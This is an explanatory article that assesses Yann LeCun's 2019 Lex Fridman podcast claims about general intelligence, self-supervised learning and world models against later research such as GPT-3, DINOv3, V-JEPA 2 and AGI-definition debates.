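# Yann LeCun's 2019 Predictions on the Lex Fridman Podcast and How They Turned Out

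## The August 2019 interview and the claims it contains

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which large neural networks learn from data. On 31 August 2019, the podcaster Lex Fridman published a 76-minute interview with him on the Artificial Intelligence podcast (*Yann LeCun*, 2019, episode listing). LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. He told Fridman that human-level AI was still far away, that machines would first have to learn how the world works, mostly by watching it, and that text alone would not teach them enough. He also argued that human intelligence is much less general than people think.

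The interview is worth revisiting because of its date. Nine months later, the AI company OpenAI published GPT-3, a program that learned from text on a far larger scale than its predecessors, and much of the field followed.

LeCun led the development of convolutional neural networks at Bell Labs from 1988. These networks slide the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, so they recognise a pen stroke wherever it appears. Their early use was reading printed and handwritten characters. In March 2019 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019).

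The conversation opened with HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. LeCun was willing to discuss what goals people should give such a machine, but he thought the question was premature. He objected that nobody yet had the technology to build one (6:23 in the transcript of *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the show later named the Lex Fridman Podcast).

### Three ways for a machine to learn

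A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training it means giving it examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The kinds of learning LeCun discussed differ mostly in where the measure of error comes from.

In supervised learning, people label examples, such as thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and the network learns to reproduce the labels. Researchers then test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. As LeCun pointed out (36:48), this procedure assumes that the examples are independent of one another and that their order doesn't matter. Most of deep learning's successes up to 2019 used supervised learning, but it requires people to label the data.

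Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels. The machine tries actions and receives rewards, such as points in a video game, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The examples are no longer independent, because what the machine sees next depends on what it does. A robot that turns left, for example, sees a different room than if it had turned right. Reinforcement learning was also slow. LeCun said (53:01) that the best methods at the time needed about 80 hours of play to reach a level on Atari games that a person reaches in about 15 minutes.

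Self-supervised learning, the kind LeCun cared about, takes its correct answers from the data itself. Researchers hide part of the input and train the network to predict it from the rest. LeCun stressed that the algorithms are the same as in supervised learning (45:42) and that only what the network predicts is different. He avoided the older name, "unsupervised learning", because specialists associate it with techniques such as clustering and the public takes it to mean machines learning with nobody in charge.

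His example (46:36) was BERT, a system from Google. He described taking a window of a dozen words, removing 15% of them, and training the machine to fill the gaps. In the twelve-word sentence "She filled the kettle, put it on the stove and made tea", that means hiding about two words, such as "kettle" and "stove". Nobody has to label anything, since the missing words are the answers. A network that fills such gaps well, over billions of words, has had to learn some grammar and at least some patterns in how people write about using kettles.

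Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their network, *BERT*, on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. For each hidden position, the network gave a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. The training penalised it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true entry, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The researchers didn't blank out every position chosen for prediction, because blanks never appear in the tasks the network does afterwards. They replaced 80% with a blank marker and 10% with a random word, and left the original word in the other 10%.

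This first stage is called pretraining. Devlin and colleagues then added one output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples of each task. This second stage took at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU processor. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, set records on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, it scored 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT.

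### Language models in August 2019

A language model is a network that learns to predict words in text. BERT predicts words in the middle of a passage and can look both ways. The classic kind, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it, uses only the context on the left, so that what it learns is

P(next word | all the words so far),

where the bar means "given". LeCun drew the same line (46:52): BERT fills in the middle, but one could have a machine "predict the future", and "that's what language models do". The difference matters in practice, because a network that predicts the next word can write. It picks a word, appends it to the text, and predicts again.

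The best-known system of this kind in August 2019 was GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced on 14 February. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a system that could write coherent text for a page or more. It had also begun to answer questions, summarise and translate without being trained for those tasks, though much less well than specialised systems. On subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable.

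OpenAI also tested GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. LeCun used a problem of this type in the interview to explain what he thought text-trained machines lacked. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. OpenAI listed "world modeling failures" among the model's faults, such as stories in which fires burn under water. So OpenAI, like LeCun, had noticed that a system could write fluently and still have a poor grasp of physical reality.

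OpenAI had at first held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. That August, it released a version with 774 million parameters but kept the largest one private. By then the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. In one experiment that OpenAI cited, 72% of readers in one group found hand-picked GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

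The interview took place before *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper covers eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the increase in size made it possible to perform a new task after seeing a few examples of it, or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. When LeCun spoke of language systems he had BERT in mind, and it would be unfair to read his remarks as a judgement on later systems. Asked whether BERT understood anything, he granted that it had "a shallow understanding of text" (47:18).

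### World models

LeCun wanted self-supervised learning to produce something more ambitious than a model of text. A world model, as he described it (1:05:49), takes the state of the world at one moment and an action, and predicts the state at the next moment. In the notation above, the ideal version would be

P(next state | present state, action).

This formula differs from the one for a language model in two ways. It predicts a state of affairs instead of a word, and it includes the machine's own actions. The second difference makes planning possible, because a machine can run the model on several candidate sequences of actions, compare the predicted results and choose the sequence that comes out best. Engineers call this procedure model predictive control.

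LeCun also thought the formula was more than anyone could achieve. He said nobody knew how to represent a full set of probabilities over something as rich as a visual scene, so a usable world model would have to rely on "something weaker" that still represented uncertainty in some way. Prediction from video was the hard case because the methods of the time produced blurry predictions.

### What he claimed

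Quoting LeCun exactly requires care because the online transcripts are machine-made. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy transcribed Fridman's episodes with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, and posted the results in *Lexicap*. A second Whisper transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* differs from his in places. At 46:10, Karpathy's version has part of the input being "maxed out", while the other has "masked out", which is clearly correct. At 1:04:10, machines "run" models of the world in one transcript and "learn" them in the other. At 14:18, the second transcript includes a phrase about having been to the zoo in the middle of a point about memory. Karpathy's does not, and Whisper may have made the phrase up. Fortune (2024) reported that engineers and researchers had never seen another transcription tool invent so much.

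Even agreement between the two transcripts is weak evidence, because the same program produced both. Both have "neural training machines" at about 14:43, almost certainly a mishearing of neural Turing machines, a design for networks with a memory. Karpathy's version also runs the speakers together. Fridman said the line about reading all the world's text and still not having enough information (1:12:26), and LeCun agreed, but it is easy to attribute the line to LeCun. It is sensible to quote briefly, check both transcripts, and listen to the recording if an argument depends on a single word.

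Five claims survive that check without trouble. The times are from Karpathy's transcript, and the other differs by a few seconds.

| Time | Claim | LeCun's words |
|---|---|---|
| 38:28 | Human intelligence is not general, so "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a bad name for the goal | "human intelligence is nothing like general" |
| 52:39 | Self-supervised learning comes before reinforcement, supervised and other kinds of learning | "a preliminary to all of the above" |
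| 56:23 | The main problem is getting machines to learn models of the world | "how do we learn models of the world?" |
| 1:03:12 | AI like the talking companion in the film *Her* is far off | "still way out of reach" |
| 1:11:17 | Real understanding of language needs grounding, a link between words and perception of the things they describe | "some level of grounding in the real world" |

### How to grade the claims

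LeCun's remark about *Her* looks the most like a forecast, but it is the hardest to score because he gave no date or probability. Had he said "a 10% chance by 2030", one could wait and see how such forecasts did on average, but "way out of reach" might mean eight years or eighty. He also named a set of obstacles and a few tests, such as asking the machine what causes wind (1:14:57). These can be graded by checking whether machines have passed the tests and, if so, whether they first cleared the obstacles. A machine that passed a test without clearing an obstacle would show that clearing it wasn't necessary.

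The claims about self-supervised learning, world models and grounding are about methods, so the evidence is which methods worked. This is fairly simple to check for self-supervised learning, by looking at which methods developers use to train leading systems, and in what order. LeCun sketched an experiment (57:48) in which a machine would study many unlabelled images or videos, and researchers would then count how many labelled examples it needed to reach a given error rate on some task. He suggested that in medical imaging, one might hope to go from a million labelled samples to about a hundred.

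The claim about world models is harder to judge. The phrase "model of the world" is loose enough that admirers and critics could disagree about whether almost any successful system has one. The fairest standard is probably LeCun's own definition, which includes states, actions and uncertainty. He also called world models the *main* problem, and they could turn out to be useful without having been the main obstacle to progress.

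LeCun claimed that grounding is necessary for understanding language, so in principle a single machine that understands language after learning only from text would disprove him. In practice, the phrases "really understand" and "some level" give him considerable room to dispute a counterexample. He also said that a body is not required, so slow progress in robotics doesn't support his claim.

LeCun said self-supervised learning was "basically all I do" (45:13), so his account of what AI needed also described his own research programme. That doesn't make it wrong, but results from laboratories with no stake in his programme should count for more than his own. All of these claims should also be graded on what he said in 2019, not on his later statements. He gave Fridman a second interview, episode 258, on the "dark matter of intelligence", after Facebook had become Meta, and he has been blunter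 about language models since 2019.

No benchmark will settle LeCun's claim that human intelligence isn't general, because its truth depends on what "general" means and on whether his argument from a thought experiment about scrambling the optic nerve supports such a strong conclusion.

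## Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun's case against the word "general" takes up about six minutes of the interview (38:28 to 44:18). When he called human intelligence "very, very specialized", Fridman objected that people can learn in many domains and combine what they learn. LeCun replied with the thought experiment about the optic nerve, then a count of mathematical functions, then a comparison with heat.

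### The scrambled optic nerve

About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. LeCun treated each fibre as a switch, on or off, so that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, receives a million bits at a time. He then imagined cutting the nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said there was "no way in hell" (40:09) that the cortex would learn to see as well as it normally does, even if this were done in infancy. His reason was that neurons in the visual cortex connect only with nearby neurons. After the operation, two points that are side by side in the world would reach distant parts of the cortex, and nothing there would link them.

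This is a fair test of specialisation because the device destroys no information. Anyone who knew its wiring could put every point back in its place. A learner that assumed nothing about which inputs belong together would do just as well after the operation as before.

A fully connected network learns shuffled images exactly as well as normal ones, on average. Each unit in its first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, which stays the same if the pixels and weights are shuffled in the same way, and training starts from random weights that have nothing to do with position. LeCun's own convolutional networks fail his test because they assume that nearby pixels are related. After a shuffle, the small window that each pattern detector covers contains unrelated points. The networks can still learn something, because later layers combine information from the whole image, but they lose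 their main advantage. On ordinary photographs, the same assumption usually lets them learn more than fully connected networks from the same number of examples.

In the closest experiments on real brains, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed a map of the visual field, with cells that responded to visual patterns much as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported in *Nature* that when only this new pathway could detect a light, the ferrets treated it as a light, not a sound. They could also tell striped patterns apart, although their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

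So a patch of cortex can take on a job it didn't evolve to do. This doesn't refute LeCun, because the rerouted fibres still formed an orderly map, with neighbouring points arriving near each other, and his device would destroy that order. But he was probably too certain about the outcome. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so fibres that used to be neighbours would still tend to fire together. A computer program could use those correlations to undo the scramble. It isn't known whether an infant's brain could do so over long distances.

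Even if LeCun is right about the cortex, his argument supports only a modest conclusion. Human vision relies on the fact that nearby points tend to belong together, which is true of every scene a person will ever look at. The argument also has little bearing on learning law or chemistry, which is closer to what Fridman had in mind.

### Counting functions

LeCun's count of Boolean functions is meant to cover everything a visual system might learn to recognise. A Boolean function gives a yes or no answer for every pattern of on-off inputs. Two inputs have four patterns, and each can get either answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Three inputs have eight patterns and 256 functions, and n inputs have 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions.

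For a million fibres, the number of possible functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), whose digit count is itself a number about 301,000 digits long. Both transcripts of the interview give the total as "two to the one million" (41:24), which is the number of patterns. Either LeCun slipped or Whisper dropped a repeated phrase.

A rough bound on the brain shows why the slip would matter. *Hostages* (2026) puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10^14 to 10^15. Suppose that a brain has 10^15 of them and each stores one bit. Each setting of those bits produces at most one function, so the brain can compute at most 2^(10^15) functions. That is far more than 2^1,000,000, so the argument would fail with the figure in the transcripts. With the correct total, the argument works. The fraction of functions the brain can compute is at most 2^(10^15) divided by 2^(2^1,000,000), which is,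 if anything, smaller than LeCun's "tiny sliver" suggests. Allowing ten or a thousand bits per synapse would make no practical difference.

But the same is true of every machine anyone could build. A machine needs at least 2^n bits of storage to be able to compute every function of n inputs. The table applies this rule to four cases, assuming each neural network parameter takes 16 bits.

| Machine | Bits of storage | Most inputs for which it could realise every function |
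|---|---|---|
| A small spam filter with a million parameters | 1.6 × 10^7 | 23 |
| A language model with a trillion parameters | 1.6 × 10^13 | 43 |
| A human brain, at one bit per synapse | 10^15 | 49 |
| A computer with one bit for every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80) | 10^80 | 265 |

Forty-nine inputs make a black-and-white picture of seven pixels by seven. By this standard a brain is extremely specialised, but so is a computer the size of the universe, and the spam filter isn't dramatically more specialised than either. People usually want to know whether a system is broad or narrow compared with other systems, and the count doesn't measure that.

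### No free lunch, and heat

The count is based on a well-known result in learning theory, David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem. For example, there are 256 yes-or-no functions of three binary inputs. If a learner sees the right answers for seven of the eight input patterns, exactly two functions fit those answers, and they give opposite answers for the eighth. If every function is equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time. Wolpert proved that, in general, every learner scores 50% on examples it hasn't seen when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems.

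Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the problems people face are nothing like a random draw from that collection. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all possible data has no pattern to exploit, and fewer than one in 500,000 strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits. But real datasets compress easily, as Goldblum and colleagues showed by using trained networks to compress the labels.

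Their most relevant experiment used tables of data on subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column, and gave the images to convolutional networks designed for photographs. These networks assume that nearby pixels are related, which was no help here because neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still made good predictions on new examples, and the researchers proved limits on their error. This is about as close as the paper's experiments come to LeCun's scrambled nerve, and it suggests that a specialised learner can be useful well outside its speciality. GPT-3, including untrained versions of the network, also assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones. A bias towards simple patterns seems to help with a very wide range of real problems.

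This reply greatly weakens the counting argument, because being unable to compute patternless functions is not much of a limitation if nobody has any use for them. LeCun's comparison with heat is more interesting because it concerns real patterns that people miss.

LeCun pointed out that physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, such as pressure, volume and temperature. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and momentum. Physicists can't track all of this detail, so they treat what is missing as entropy and the energy in it as heat. He said the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that "we are just not wired to perceive" (43:33). He argued that people likewise feel that their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the tasks outside their comprehension.

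Structure can hide in what looks like noise. A good cipher is a short program that turns a readable message into apparent gibberish that nobody can read by eye. So there are simple, useful problems that an unaided brain can't solve, which is a better argument for LeCun's view than the count. But people can describe this problem, and they have built machines that solve it. People can also imagine many things they can't do, and LeCun himself had just described a task that he thought no visual cortex could learn.

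One can also accept that humans aren't general and still keep the idea of AGI, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy did in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He defined a general intelligence as one that can acquire any efficiently learnable capability. By that definition, humans would be only partly general, and a machine could be more general.

### The dispute with Hassabis

The disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes how LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, attacked the concept on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said human generality was an illusion and gave chess as an example. He argued that people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to search many possible lines of play.

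Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, is general in this sense because it can run any program. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

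LeCun gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper with three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they have mixed up the two terms and say that humans are neither general nor universal. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, they write, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This repeats the 2019 counting argument without the numbers and reuses one of its phrases. They also repeat the explanation from the heat argument that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

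LeCun's standard excludes everything, but Hassabis's is so broad that almost any programmable machine would meet it. A home computer from the 1980s with unlimited time and memory could run any learning algorithm ever written, so it would count as general. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive than his appeal to Turing machines, because it concerns what real, limited brains have done. He defended the word "general" without claiming that AGI had arrived. In January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos.

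### Replacing AGI, or measuring it

In the 2019 conversation, "human-level" intelligence came up as a better name for the goal (44:18). By February 2025 LeCun was using "Advanced Machine Intelligence", Meta's term, which he pronounced like *ami*, the French word for friend, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The 2026 paper proposes a third name, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", for a system that could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do and to do useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

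They reject existing definitions of AGI as impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to measure. OpenAI, for example, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and they object that testing this would require an ever-growing list of tasks. Their table of failed definitions quotes the same wording again, but credits it to other researchers and finds a different fault with it.

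Measuring the speed of learning makes sense because it distinguishes a quick learner from a system that has already seen the answers. But the speed has to be measured on some set of tasks, and the paper doesn't specify which ones have "utility". The definition is also very broad. Most people who talk about AGI would be satisfied with a machine that could learn to beat humans at anything humans do, and if that is what AGI means, much of the disagreement is about the name.

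The paper's claim that specialised systems will outperform broad ones has more substance. Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry, and they point to AlphaFold, which DeepMind built for the protein task. However, they allow that a broad system might keep up if it develops specialised parts internally. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. Because of that exception, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

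*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and uses people as the standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from intelligence testing to divide thinking into ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and working memory. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and physical skills are left out. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Between the two models, on-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to 7 points out of 10, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

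LeCun and his co-authors call this definition inconsistent because human thinking isn't general. That objection applies only to the label, since one can measure how closely a machine matches an educated adult without believing that the adult is general. The scoring is a more serious problem. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90%, although it might be unable to learn a new job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the plain average. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming a precise comparison group, but notes that it doesn't specify whether answering when prompted is enough.

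Having a definition hasn't ended the arguments. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then criticised Marcus for switching to a different and harder list of requirements.

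### The breadth of language models

Large language models (LLMs) can write code, explain tax law and solve mathematical problems with the same set of parameters. In their *Nature* article *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that such models already have the kind of general intelligence humans have. They called LeCun's view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too far removed from what most people in AI are discussing. That seems to describe fairly how people use the word "general", but it doesn't answer LeCun's argument.

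LeCun's arguments don't address an older, statistical meaning of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single "general factor", which typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. This is partly because newer models are better at everything. In a separate analysis of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 64% once developers began releasing models specialised for reasoning, but the last group contained only four models. By this measure, both people and LLMs show general intelligence, whatever fraction of possible functions they can compute.

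The breadth of LLMs is compatible with LeCun's view that people are specialised and, as the table shows, doesn't refute the count. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they are broad across the things people write about. But their breadth is evidence against the idea that a machine needs a separate design for each intellectual task. Goldblum and colleagues had already observed that general-purpose networks were replacing specialised ones in one field after another.

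LeCun's remaining objection is that knowing a lot isn't the same as being able to learn. According to The Decoder, he has quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage gives that objection some support, because a person who starts an unfamiliar job can remember on Friday what they learned on Monday. But this is a specific weakness that researchers can test and engineers can work on. It doesn't follow from the number of Boolean functions, and a machine could overcome it while still computing only a tiny fraction of them.

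## Self-supervised learning and predictive models of the world

If intelligence is mostly the ability to learn quickly, a machine needs a way to acquire the background knowledge that makes quick learning possible. In 2019, LeCun proposed that machines could acquire it by learning to predict. This approach already worked for text but worked badly for video, and he had a specific theory of why.

### Words and video frames

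When a network like BERT fills a gap in a text, it spreads probability over the possible words, so "kettle" and "saucepan" both get a share if both would fit. LeCun put the number of possible words at about 100,000 (48:20), which a computer can easily handle. Nobody can list all possible pictures in the same way, because even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^9,864 possible versions.

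The simplest alternative is to have the network output one image and to penalise the squared difference between that image and what really happened. LeCun used his own head as the example (49:20), since it might turn left or right at any moment. Call left −1 and right +1, and make them equally likely. If the network predicts x, its average penalty is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1,

which is smallest at x = 0. A network that always predicted "right" would be exactly correct half the time, yet its average penalty would be 2, twice as bad as the penalty for an answer that is never correct. On a screen, the zero appears as a blur of both positions. A vector of two probabilities avoids the problem, because (0.5, 0.5) is simply the right answer.

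The blur mattered to LeCun because "you can't do planning with blurry predictions" (51:11). He thought a network could easily generate what follows in a deterministic game from a few frames and the player's next move, but the real world and most games aren't deterministic.

This diagnosis has held up fairly well. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) also explain in *DINOv3* that text is easier because it is discrete, while images are continuous. But LeCun drew the contrast too sharply. A language model has no list of all possible sentences either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^60 strings of twelve words. Instead, it predicts one word at a time. Researchers at DeepMind had done the same with pixels in 2016, giving each one a vector of 256 probabilities. Their pictures were sharp, but small and slow to produce, so by 2019 the obstacle was partly the amount of computation required.

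### The argument from driving

LeCun's case for world models started from how slowly machines learned by trial and error. The Atari programs needed 80 hours to match 15 minutes of human play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, needed the equivalent of 200 years of play against itself to learn a single map with a single type of player (53:16). A car that learned this way would have to drive for millions of hours and run off a cliff several times before it learned to avoid cliffs.

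Most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours without an accident. LeCun said this is because they already know what will happen if they turn the wheel towards a cliff. Babies learn at eight or nine months that unsupported objects fall, and the same physics applies on every road. He concluded that people have a predictive model of the world that includes uncertainty, and that most of the learning happened long before the first driving lesson (54:26 to 55:56).

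A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, so driving lessons are a tiny part of the relevant experience. LeCun's point was that this makes it unfair to compare the teenager with a network that starts from random numbers. The comparison is good evidence that a learner needs a lot of knowledge before it starts the task.

The argument shows that people bring some knowledge to learning to drive, but it doesn't show that this knowledge is a model they run forward to compare actions. Evolution may have supplied some of it, and a driving instructor supplies more in words, as LeCun allowed. A driver might also have absorbed a strong sense that some movements of the wheel are dangerous near a cliff, without simulating the fall.

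### A design in four parts

Near the end of the interview (1:05:46 to 1:08:11), LeCun outlined a design for a whole machine with four parts. The first is a fixed objective that measures how content the machine is. He compared this objective to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The second part learns to predict the objective's future values. The third, a world model, predicts the results of each action, and the fourth searches for the best course of action.

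Suppose the machine has to fetch a cup from the far side of a candle. The action chooser proposes reaching straight across. The world model predicts a hand in the flame, and the objective predictor predicts high discontent. The chooser then proposes a path around the candle. The predicted discontent is lower, so the machine takes that path. LeCun added that such a machine can be stupid because its model is wrong, its objective is bad, or it fails to find a good plan.

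As LeCun said, the planning method is an old one from control engineering. The new and difficult part was learning the world model from observation. Planning is also harder than his sketch suggests. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans, so the machine can't try them all, and small errors in the model add up as it plans further ahead.

### Text

LeCun was right about self-supervised learning for text. Developers of every leading LLM now first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text with self-supervised learning. They then tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. In a keynote at the ECCV computer vision conference in September 2026, LeCun put the amount of text used to pretrain a typical LLM at about 20 trillion words, some 6,000 times as much as for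 BERT.

Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning for the reason LeCun gave. A network with random parameters would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. A pretrained model solves some problems from the start, and reinforcement learning can build on those. This was still the safest part of his forecast, because BERT and GPT-2 already existed and specialists could see the trend, while extending it to images and video was a bolder prediction.

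### Images and the test with few labels

In *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), Assran, Caron and colleagues ran almost exactly the experiment LeCun had proposed. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

They made two altered versions of each photograph, hid patches of one, and trained the network to give both versions the same internal description, called a representation. The network never had to redraw the missing pixels. The danger with this method is "collapse", in which the network gives every picture the same representation and so matches them all perfectly. The researchers prevented it partly by rewarding the network for using its full range of outputs. They then introduced the labels, with these best results:

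| Labels per category | Total labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 57.1% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 66.4% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 72.4% |
| About 13 | About 13,000 | 75.7% |

ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, reaches about 76% when trained on all 1.3 million labels. So self-supervision cut the number of labels needed about a hundredfold, though partly because of a newer network design. LeCun had hoped to cut a million labels to a hundred, which is impossible here because 100 labels can't cover 1,000 categories. The experiment is also evidence against predicting pixels, at least when labels are scarce. With one label per category, the best network that had learned by redrawing missing patches scored 12.3%.

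LeCun's own example was medical imaging, and an independent group in Hamburg tested it. In *Self-Supervision for Medical Image Classification*, Nielsen, Wenderoth and colleagues (2023) used images of bone marrow cells, the digestive tract and skin lesions, and matched the best published results on all three with about 100 labels per class. For the bone marrow cells, that means at most 2,100 labels, compared with about 120,000 in the full training set. However, they started from a network already pretrained on ImageNet, so it hadn't learned from medical images alone.

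*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* describes a system that learned from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports, without explicit labels, and performed about as well as radiologists. This saves labelling work, but the reports contain a great deal of human judgement, so the result isn't a clean test of learning by observation.

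By 2025, a network trained on images without labels or captions nearly matched the best systems on ImageNet. In 2019 LeCun described how Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags on billions of Instagram pictures (57:13). For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues at Meta used Instagram images without the hashtags. They selected about 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion and used them to train a network with 6.7 billion parameters. They then froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top. It scored 88.4% on ImageNet, compared with 89.3% for the best network trained with captions and 89.5% for the best trained with labels, though the last figure comes from a slightly different test.

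DINOv3's score shows that a network can learn useful image features without labels. It doesn't measure how many labels this saves, because the classifier was trained on the full set of ImageNet labels. LeCun was right about the direction for images, and his figure of about 100 labels was roughly right per class, though not in total.

### Sharp video, and a change of target

When Fridman asked what other kinds of self-supervision might work for visual scenes, LeCun joked, "if I knew, I wouldn't tell you" (49:48). Diffusion models turned out to be one way to avoid the blur, even though they use the same squared penalty that he blamed for it.

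Engineers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to predict the clean version. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. In the example of the head, suppose the network's input v is the true position plus noise of typical size s. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then tanh(v/s²), where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. With heavy noise, say s = 3 and v = 1, the prediction is 0.11, which is close to 0, the useless blur. With light noise, say s = 0.5 and v = 0.5, it is 0.96. As the noise shrinks, the prediction settles on one side at random, so about fifty of a hundred runs will produce a head turned left.

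Researchers at Berkeley showed in June 2020 that diffusion could produce high-quality images, and in 2024 OpenAI's Sora used it to make videos up to a minute long. A diffusion model can draw examples from the whole range of possible frames without computing a probability for each one. That is a good match for the "something weaker" LeCun had said a usable world model would need.

LeCun now says that predicting pixels is the wrong goal. In his ECCV keynote he gave the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. What it records next may depend on whether somebody walks in, which cannot be determined from the current frame. This is true, but a diffusion model can generate both outcomes without predicting which will happen. His better argument is that a model that draws every leaf on a tree uses most of its computation on details that do not matter for planning. But in 2019 he suggested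 training models by having them predict video frames and fill in hidden parts of images (58:00), so his current view does not count as a prediction he made then.

### V-JEPA 2

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the aim is to learn which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the idea on robots among the papers LeCun has co-written.

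The team first trained a network with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict representations of those parts. A slowly updated copy of the network supplied the correct answers, which helped prevent collapse. Then they froze this network and trained a smaller one to predict how a scene's representation changes when a robot arm moves. The smaller network's training data was less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no rewards and no labels marking which attempts had succeeded.

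A person gives the robot a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The system uses its model to predict the outcomes of 800 possible movements, concentrates on those that come closest to the photograph, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen move, and the system then observes the scene again and replans. This is recognisably LeCun's 2019 design, except that a person supplies the objective and the system does not learn to predict it.

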